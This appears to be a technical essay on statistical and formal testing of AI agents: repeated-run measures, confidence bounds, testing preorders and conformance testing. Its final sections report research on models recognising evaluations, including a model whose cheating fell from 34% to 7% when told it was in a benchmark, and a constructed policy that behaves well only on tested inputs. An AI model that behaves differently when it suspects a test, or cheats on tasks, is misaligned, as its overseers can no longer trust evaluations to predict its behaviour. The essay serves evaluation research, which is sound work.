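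Consistency across runs matters when an operator decides what to delegate. GPT-6 Astra gave the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, so a few trial runs would usually show whether it can do a job. Kimi-K3 was inconsistent on 408 tasks, so a successful trial run is much weaker evidence that the next will succeed.

An average can also rise while the agent gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on a separate set of Thinkingbox tasks. Pass@1 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. The success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126, and stayed the same on 90. Much of this is noise, since only 164 of the 417 changes were large enough for their 95% confidence intervals to exclude zero. But if even one of the falls is real, the old version is not below the new one in the must preorder, and the operator can't assume that all of the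 old version's test results carry over.

### Sixteen correct answers to four similar questions

Users also phrase the same request in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Google that measures consistency across repeated runs and variants of a question. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

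The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same reasoning but might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. The researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people had solved it, and they kept only questions that some model had failed during development. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on everyday questions.

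Eighteen models answered each question six times. The paper's main measures use four answers to each of the four questions in a family. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of these 16 answers is correct, and family pass^4 is the probability that all of them are.

Family pass^4 is the product of the four questions' pass^4 estimates, so one mistake has a large effect. Suppose a model answers each question six times and makes one mistake in total. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers to that question avoid the mistake, so its pass^4 estimate is 1/3. The other three questions each score 1, so the family also scores 1/3, even though 23 of the 24 answers were correct.

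The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On a single try, the five were right 96% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by only 6.6 points on pass@1 but by 29.4 points on family pass^4.

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Running the model again would not help with those. The other half came from questions that the model sometimes answered correctly.

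No comparable figure exists for people. Individual raters solved 90.8% of the original questions, but they attempted each one only once and never saw the variants.

### How far the comparison with may and must holds

May and must results can differ only when different schedulers produce different success probabilities. Repeated runs under fixed conditions are samples from one distribution with a single success probability p, so may and must agree. Pass@k and pass^k are both calculated from p but can still be far apart. If p is 0.95, pass@20 is almost 1 and pass^20 is 0.36.

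Both measures also depend on k. The table shows how quickly pass^k falls.

| Success probability of one run | pass^20 | pass^100 | pass^1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time looks excellent at k = 20, but if it handles 1,000 independent cases a day, it gets through only about 37% of days without a failure. The operator should therefore choose k to match the intended use and report p as well.

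As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any p above 0, and pass^k approaches 0 for any p below 1. In the limit, the two measures separate possible success from certain success, which is closer to the 1984 definitions. But the limit is of little use for judging language models. When a model samples from its full output distribution, every possible next word has a nonzero probability, so on almost any task that the agent can do at all, some run would succeed and some run would fail. Nearly every agent would then have a pass@k close to 1 and a pass^k close to 0 at large k, so an operator needs a pass mark for p, such as the 0.95 threshold used earlier for outcome sets.

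Pass@k also assumes that the agent can start again. Thinkingbox restores the database before each run, but a company can't always undo a refund or a cancelled booking. Since most failed runs had already called a tool that changes records, a second attempt would often begin in a worse position than the first. Pass@k is more useful for code, where an operator can run automatic checks on 20 programs and keep one that passes.

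### Variants as nondeterministic choices

Variants of a question resemble nondeterministic choice more closely than repeated runs do, because nobody can reliably assign a probability to the next user's wording. Suppose an agent's success probabilities on four variants are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the wording is a nondeterministic choice, the must value is the lowest of these, 0.5. The average, 0.875, holds only if all four wordings are equally common. Family pass^4 requires four successes on every variant, so it is 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. An operator who wants something close to a must value should report the success rate on the worst variant.

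In one family of four spatial reasoning questions from Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, 28% of answers to that variant were correct, compared with 97% for the other three. The family average was 79%, which describes neither case well. The score on the worst of the four variants is still only an upper limit on the must value, because another wording could be harder.

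This kind of failure is common. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Consistently correct answers to one wording, even over many runs, are therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another wording correctly.

Thinkingbox mixes the two kinds of choice. Its simulated user words the later messages differently from run to run, so each success rate is an average over the wordings that GPT-5.4-mini tends to produce. In testing theory, the simulated user is one randomised scheduler, and an easy one, because the researchers told it to cooperate, keep to its goal and avoid inventing facts. Even so, automatic judges flagged 6.3% of its later messages as unsupported or contradictory, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages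 they checked. A customer who misremembers an order number or changes the request halfway through is a different scheduler, and the agent's success rate with that customer could be much lower.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in n independent runs. If its failure rate is q, the probability of this record is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If the failure rate were 1% or more, the agent would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. An operator who observes 300 clean runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

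To find the bound for any n, we solve (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

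A perfect score on a Thinkingbox task is therefore compatible with an underlying failure rate of one in seven. Some perfect scores are also luck. If an agent had a 0.95 probability of success on each run of 100 tasks, we would expect it to pass all 20 runs on about 36 of them.

Guaranteeing a low failure rate on many tasks at once takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on every one of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, we could allow each task an error probability of 0.05/507. Each task would then need 918 runs without a failure, or about 465,000 runs in total, compared with the 10,140 done for each model.

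Testing alone cannot feasibly show that a failure rate is very low. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts.

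Each failure also raises the bound. One failure in 300 runs raises it from 0.99% to about 1.6%, and the operator would need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. The number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit the operator wants to show. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives an example with a simulated robot that needs fewer runs, where about 45 without a failure show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

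Operators can turn these bounds into an automatic decision. In *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes only if the lower confidence limit on its success probability reaches the pass mark. With the exact interval in the paper's proof and a 5% error level, a pass mark of 0.95 requires 72 runs without a failure. The table gives 59, fewer than 72, because the paper's interval splits the 5% error between its two ends.

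The bound on the failure rate also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality and warns that it can greatly overestimate the rate. For 300 runs without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.1%, while the exact calculation gives 0.99%. An operator who used Hoeffding's inequality might reject an agent they would have accepted using the exact calculation.

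### When the runs are not independent

These calculations assume that runs are independent and have the same failure rate, and a shared cause of failure can break that assumption. Suppose a booking tool is down on one day in ten, and the agent always succeeds when the tool is up. The failure rate over many days is 10%. But if the operator does all 300 runs on one day, there is a 90% chance that they all succeed. The operator could then infer a failure rate below 1%, even though the 300 runs provide little more information than a single run. Spreading the runs over many days would reveal the outages.

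*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a hidden condition shared by the runs can raise pass^k above pᵏ but never lower it. In the example, p is 0.9, so 20 independent runs would all succeed with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, but the chance that 20 runs on the same day all succeed is 0.9. The paper recommends investigating any large gap between pass^k and pᵏ before treating the runs as independent. Operators should compare them separately for each task, since differences between tasks also create a gap.

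Missing runs can also bias the results. In a trial run for *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), three models reached their daily usage limits after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent pass@1 by up to 15%. The full study replaced those models. Its average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks that take people at most five minutes to 52.1% on those that take at least two hours, so a lack of failures on short tasks is little evidence of how an agent will do on long ones.

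More runs on the same tasks do little to reduce the uncertainty about other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds 48% of the time. The standard error of this average is 7.3 percentage points, and most of it would remain even with thousands of attempts at each task. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would wrongly give 2.5 points. The 7.3-point figure assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work, which Li and colleagues don't claim about their own tasks.

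Test results also apply only if the agent stays the same. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5% with high reasoning effort and 63.1% with low effort, so an operator who lowers the effort to save money needs to test again.

Finally, the operator should decide the number of runs in advance. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, which can save a lot of testing. But someone who recalculates an ordinary bound after each batch and stops at the first good result has more than one chance to be wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that remain valid whenever the operator stops, though they require somewhat more runs.

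### Why no number of runs establishes a must result

One successful run shows that an agent may pass a test, and one failed run shows that it does not pass in every run. No finite number of successes can show that every run succeeds. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 97% chance of passing 300 in a row. More successes lower the upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound never reaches zero, and there is always some chance that the true rate is above it.

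A must result with a pass mark allows some failures, but it has to hold under every scheduler. Runs with cooperative users can support it only for cooperative users. The operator can test several kinds of user separately and report the worst bound, but that bound covers only the kinds tested. To cover every kind of user, the operator needs an argument about how the agent works.

A partial proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers programs for which a proof covers all but a small part of the inputs. If the uncovered part has probability w and the program fails there with probability r, the overall failure rate is w · r. Suppose w is 0.001 and the target is one failure in a billion. Testing then only has to show that r is at most one in a million, which takes about three million runs without a failure on the uncovered inputs, instead of three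 billion on all inputs. If w is below the target, no runs are needed.

An operator can rarely prove anything about a language-model agent's answers, but can prove that a shield around the agent blocks certain actions, such as issuing a refund without a valid order number.

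## A limited test suite and a policy that recognises it

The may and must preorders compare two agents on every possible test. An operator has only a test suite, perhaps a few hundred tasks, and the bounds from repeated runs apply only to those tasks. An agent can pass every task, however often the operator runs it, and still behave badly in a situation the suite doesn't cover.

### Preorders relative to a suite

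To get a version of the preorders in *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* for a suite 𝒯, we keep the definitions and restrict the tests. For finite processes:

- P is below Q in the may preorder for 𝒯 if max(T, P) ≤ max(T, Q) for every test T in 𝒯.
- P is below Q in the must preorder for 𝒯 if min(T, P) ≤ min(T, Q) for every test T in 𝒯.

Both relations are still reflexive and transitive, so an operator who tests every upgrade on the same suite can chain the results. But a must comparison no longer guarantees safety. The proof of that guarantee for the full preorders uses an opposite test for each test T, which the suite might not contain.

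Suppose the only test in the suite waits for the agent to finish. Agent A finishes and can do nothing else. Agent B also finishes, but will delete the customer's account if someone requests it. The test doesn't include that request, so A is below B in the must preorder for this suite, even though B can do something dangerous that A can't. The suite needs a separate alarm test for each action the operator wants to forbid.

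### A policy with two opening messages

Let x and y be two ways for a customer to open a conversation, say "I need help with an order" and "My parcel never arrived". Consider a good agent G and a faulty agent F:

G = x.good + y.good

F = x.good + y.bad

Here "good" and "bad" stand for everything the agent does in the rest of the conversation. Let 𝒯 be any set of tests that can open only with x. The tests can have any length, make random choices and vary all their later messages.

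Take any test T in 𝒯 and run it with F. Before the opening message, T can only take internal steps of its own, and these don't affect the agent. The first step they take together is x, and after it F is in exactly the state that G would be in. Every run with F therefore corresponds to a run with G that has the same probability and the same result, so

outcomes of T on F = outcomes of T on G, for every T in 𝒯.

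The two agents are equivalent in both preorders for the suite 𝒯, so if G must pass every test in it, F must too. But a test outside the suite that opens with y and succeeds if the agent handles the case properly has outcome 1 on G and 0 on F. The distance from G to F, measured as the largest fall in the guaranteed probability of passing, is 0 on the suite and 1, the maximum, on all tests.

Repeating the suite can't reveal the fault, because no run reaches the faulty branch. After 300 clean runs, the 1% bound on the failure rate holds only for conversations that open with x. If 30% of real customers open with y, the agent fails 30% of its customers. Another million runs would lower the bound without changing the failure rate for real customers.

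A policy like F can arise by accident, for instance if its training data contained few messages like y. The opening message also stands for any feature that differs between testing and deployment, such as an empty purchase history, an implausible date or a simulated customer who is unusually polite. A policy that behaves well whenever it detects such a feature has the same structure as F.

### Complete suites for machines with few states

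A limited suite is enough if we know something about the system in advance. A suite is *complete* for a class of systems if every system in the class passes the suite exactly when it meets the specification. For the class that contains only G and F, one test that opens with y is complete.

The oldest results of this kind are for finite-state machines, which read an input, return an output and move to a new state. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 found a method that works when the specification has n states, no two of which behave alike, and the implementation has at most m. The tester also assumes that the implementation is deterministic, accepts every input and can be reset. The tests reach each state of the specification, apply every input sequence of length up to m − n + 1 from there, and end with inputs that tell the specification's states apart.

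This works because an implementation that passes must contain at least n different states. At most m − n others remain, so m − n further inputs are enough to reach any of them, and one more input checks each step from there. But the number of sequences grows quickly with the number of extra states. With ten possible inputs, each state must be tested with ten sequences of length 1 if the implementation has no extra states, and with a million sequences of length 6 if it has five.

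Some of this growth is unavoidable. A machine that misbehaves only if the first six digits after a reset match a secret code needs just seven states. But there are a million possible codes and each run can try only one, so any suite with fewer than a million runs misses at least one such machine.

*Finite complete suites for CSP refinement testing* (Peleska, Huang and Cavalcanti, 2019) gives finite test suites for failures refinement in CSP, which is the must preorder when processes can't diverge. Suppose the specification has p states once we rewrite it so that each trace leads to a single state, and the implementation has at most q states. As the two follow the same trace, they pass through at most pq pairs of states. The shortest route to any reachable pair never repeats a pair, so it has at most pq − 1 actions.

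Therefore, if the implementation can ever perform a forbidden action, or refuse something it shouldn't, it can do so after at most pq − 1 actions. With p = 3 and q = 10, it is enough to test traces of up to 29 actions and check the next step after each. The implementation may be nondeterministic, so the tester also has to assume that repeating a test often enough will reveal every choice the implementation can make.

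A neural policy can have a bounded number of states, but the bound can be too large to use for testing. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and room for 200,000 of them can hold about 10^1,000,000 different full contexts. This is a valid bound on the model's part of the state, but the test suite it requires is impossible to run. A small recurrent controller that stores 64 numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2^2048 memory states, which is also far too many.

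A controller without memory can meet the assumption. If it is deterministic and receives only a few hundred different observations, one test per observation makes a complete suite. If it is random, the operator can instead check its action probabilities for each observation. Exact verification is already practical for these same small policies.

### Conformance testing

Many testers of reactive software use a relation called input-output conformance, or *ioco*, which Jan Tretmans introduced in the 1990s. The tester controls the inputs and the system controls the outputs. If the system produces nothing and is waiting for input, the tester records the silence as an observation of its own. An implementation I conforms to a specification S if, for every trace σ of S, with silences included,

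out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ).

After any trace the specification describes, the implementation can produce only outputs the specification allows, and can be silent only where the specification can be. If the specification is the machine that always makes coffee, neither the machine that never makes coffee nor the machine that may or may not make it conforms, because both can be silent where the specification allows only coffee.

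To use ioco, the tester assumes that the implementation behaves like some transition system that accepts every input in every state. A chat agent nearly meets this assumption because a customer can type anything at any turn, although the agent might ignore messages that arrive during a tool call. Silence is harder to establish because the tester has to choose a time limit, and a ten-minute limit would wrongly classify an agent as silent if its tool call takes an hour.

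Tests generated by Tretmans's method never fail an implementation that conforms. The full set of these tests detects every implementation that doesn't conform, but this set is usually infinite, and a finite part of it can miss faults. The ioco relation also does not constrain behaviour after traces outside the specification. If the specification describes only conversations that open with x, then F conforms to it, whatever F does after y. The operator has to add y to the specification before any method based on ioco can generate a test for it.

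*Model-based testing of probabilistic systems* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2018) extends the relation to probabilities. The tester runs each test many times and checks whether some scheduler for the specification could plausibly have produced the observed frequencies. If the specification sets the probability of approving a claim at 0.7, for example, 1,000 runs should give between 672 and 728 approvals about 95% of the time. The tester chooses the small probability that a correct implementation fails, and more runs make a faulty one less likely to pass the tests that could expose it.

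This extension assumes that runs are independent and have the same probabilities. A neural policy can meet that assumption fairly well if the operator freezes its weights and settings and clears its memory between runs. The extension still needs a test that starts with y.

### A minimum probability for every step

In *Bisimulation through Probabilistic Testing*, Larsen and Skou (1991) give the tester the extra power to copy the process partway through a run and try a different continuation on each copy. In the processes they study, each possible result of an action has a stated probability, and there is no nondeterministic choice between them.

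Larsen and Skou compare processes by bisimilarity, which is stricter than the must preorder. Two processes are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and the resulting states are again bisimilar. They prove that if every possible step has at least some minimum probability ε, tests can, with probability as close to 1 as the tester likes, distinguish two processes that aren't bisimilar.

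The tester can use the minimum to calculate how many copies to make. For ε = 0.01, 459 copies are enough to observe any given step with 99% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean runs. Without a minimum, any number of copies the tester chose could be too few to observe a rare step with that confidence.

Language models don't have a useful minimum probability for visible actions. Some sampling settings drop every token whose probability is below a fraction of the most likely token's, say 5%. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the most likely token has a probability of at least 1/100,000, so every remaining token has a probability of at least one in two million. But a visible action usually takes many tokens. If an action takes ten tokens, each at that minimum, its probability is about 10⁻⁶³, and no tester can make enough copies to observe it.

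An operator can make the assumption hold for a small controller by removing every action with a probability below 0.01 and rescaling the rest, so that each remaining action has a probability of at least 0.01. The operator then tests and deploys the rescaled controller.

Neural policies are easier to copy than most physical systems because an operator can save a conversation and continue it many times, as long as the databases behind the tools are restored too. But the minimum applies only to the agent's own random steps. The customer chooses the opening message, and copies of F made after x never show what F does after y.

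### Comparing two processes in one environment

An operator needs two agents to be equivalent only in the environment where they will work. Larsen defined such a comparison for processes without probabilities, and *Bisimilarity and Simulatability of Processes Parameterized by Join Interactions* (Grabmayer and Murgia, 2025) restates it. The environment e is a transition system whose steps determine which actions the processes can perform. We write p ∼ₑ q if p and q are bisimilar with respect to e.

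Suppose p ∼ₑ q and the environment can perform an action a and move to e′. Then for every a-step from p to some p′, q must have an a-step to some q′ that is bisimilar to p′ with respect to e′, and the same must hold with p and q exchanged. The definition places no condition on actions that the environment doesn't permit. G and F are therefore bisimilar in an environment that permits only x as an opening message, but not in one that also permits y.

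Some environments reveal more differences than others. An environment f discriminates at least as well as e if f distinguishes every pair of processes that e distinguishes. Larsen's main result is that, under two conditions, this holds exactly when f simulates e, meaning that f can match every step of e and keep matching from then on:

f simulates e if and only if p ∼_f q implies p ∼ₑ q for all p and q.

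One direction holds without conditions. Suppose f simulates e, and p and q are bisimilar with respect to f. Whenever e permits an action a and moves to e′, f can also perform a and move to some f′ that simulates e′. Since p and q are bisimilar with respect to f, every a-step of p has a matching a-step of q, and the resulting processes are bisimilar with respect to f′. The same argument applies at every later step, so p and q are also bisimilar with respect to e.

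The other direction took Larsen several months to prove. It requires both environments to be image-finite, meaning that from each reachable state, each action leads to only finitely many next states. The set of processes must also contain a.p for every process p in the set and every action a, as well as the choice between any finite number of its members.

Agents built from software plausibly meet the second condition, because a developer can wrap an agent in code that performs one action first, or that chooses among several agents based on the first message. F is a wrapper of this kind. So if testing fails to simulate deployment, someone could probably build two agents that behave alike in testing and differently in deployment. The theorem doesn't show whether the operator's own agent is one of them.

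### What deployment has to share with testing

For a comparison made in testing to hold in deployment, testing has to simulate deployment. If a customer, a tool or another agent can do something in deployment, some test must be able to do the same at a matching point in the conversation. Tests may also include situations that never occur in deployment.

It isn't enough for testing to contain the same sequences of actions as deployment. Suppose a customer opens a case (a) and then receives a refund (b) or a replacement (c). In testing, each simulated customer decides in advance which of the two to accept. In deployment, some customers will accept either:

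testing = a.b + a.c

deployment = a.(b + c)

One agent decides internally, as it opens the case, whether to offer both remedies or neither. A second decides whether to offer only a refund or only a replacement. In testing they are bisimilar, because each simulated customer may or may not get the remedy it wants from either agent. But a real customer who will accept either remedy always gets one from the second agent and may get nothing from the first. The suite included every sequence of actions but no customer who would accept either remedy.

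Larsen's comparison requires the two processes to go through the same environment in step. An operator often lacks that much control, for instance when another company runs the environment. Grabmayer and Murgia study a weaker comparison, which joins each process to the environment and compares the two combined processes. It agrees with Larsen's whenever the environment is deterministic (each action leads to only one next state), but in general it distinguishes fewer processes. When the question is only whether one process can simulate the other, the two approaches always agree, and the same result about environments holds.

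Simulation also ignores frequencies. If y opens 1% of test conversations and 30% of real ones, testing can simulate deployment and still give a success rate that is far too high. To apply a success rate from testing to deployment, an operator needs tests with the same mix of cases, or a separate bound for each kind of case.

One way to get both is to draw the tests from deployment. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that runs a new model on de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. If y opens 30% of those conversations, a random sample of 300 is virtually certain to include it. OpenAI already draws many of its ordinary evaluations from production traffic, and believes that models cannot recognise these as tests.

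A new agent tested on old conversations gives different answers from those recorded, so the customer's recorded next message may no longer fit. A random sample of 100,000 old conversations also has a 90% chance of missing a trigger that occurs in one conversation in a million.

The operator can also restrict the inputs that the agent receives in deployment. Suppose a web form replaces free text with twelve types of request, and the software passes the agent a fixed sentence for each. If a conversation has at most three such turns, there are 12³ = 1,728 full-length sequences, and a suite can include all of them. The order details that the agent reads from a database are still inputs, so the tests have to cover those too. For a narrow task, restricting the inputs is often more realistic than anticipating everything a customer might type.

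### How often recent models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses these tests to track how easily a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the work to a wider audience. In 96% of episodes in one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

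In its November 2026 system card for the same model, Anthropic used a different measure, which cheema (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company ran automated audits of the model's behaviour. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

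| Model | Share of audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The 96% and the 43% estimate different things and come from different sets of tasks. An episode in which the model considers whether it is in a test, decides that it isn't and carries on still counts towards the 96%. The 43% depends on a link between the internal readouts and a choice, and the model need not mention a test.

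### What would show that behaviour changes

How often a model says it suspects a test doesn't show how much that suspicion affects its behaviour. The model may behave as it would have without the suspicion, or respond to a test it never mentions. Anthropic's score is more relevant because it concerns the model's choices, but it relies on a judge's reading of the internal evidence and doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

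Sorting the episodes of one test by whether the model voiced suspicion wouldn't settle this either. The tasks that look most artificial might also be the most tempting or the most difficult, and then the two groups would differ even if suspicion had no effect. The operator needs to run the same tasks under two conditions that differ only in the signs of a test, and compare the rates of bad behaviour:

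effect = Pr(bad behaviour | signs of a test) − Pr(bad behaviour | no signs of a test).

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The task tempted a model to cheat, and in one condition the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%, and a difference that small would need about 1,200 runs per condition to be statistically significant. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the result is relevant to both.

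These findings come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and their author calls them very tentative. Still, a change from 34% to 7% is large, and it is the pattern we would expect from a policy like F. Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the environments in peralice's own benchmark, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap. An operator who had run only the benchmark would have been too optimistic about the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks.

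Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. The evaluations used long tasks in which the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in real use, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose.

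Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's objective shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may explain why peralice's extra line, which mentions both a benchmark and what the benchmark measures, had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, although the two experiments used different tasks.

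A null result from adding such a line is weak evidence. If a model already suspects a test in 96% of episodes, telling it that it is being tested adds almost no information, and it could behave the same way in both conditions because it recognised the test in both. It would be more informative to remove the signs of a test, or to use decisions from real deployment as the comparison.

Real customers open with y, so a comparison with deployment would expose F, but only after F had mishandled some of their cases. The operator should therefore begin with a small share of customers and reversible actions.
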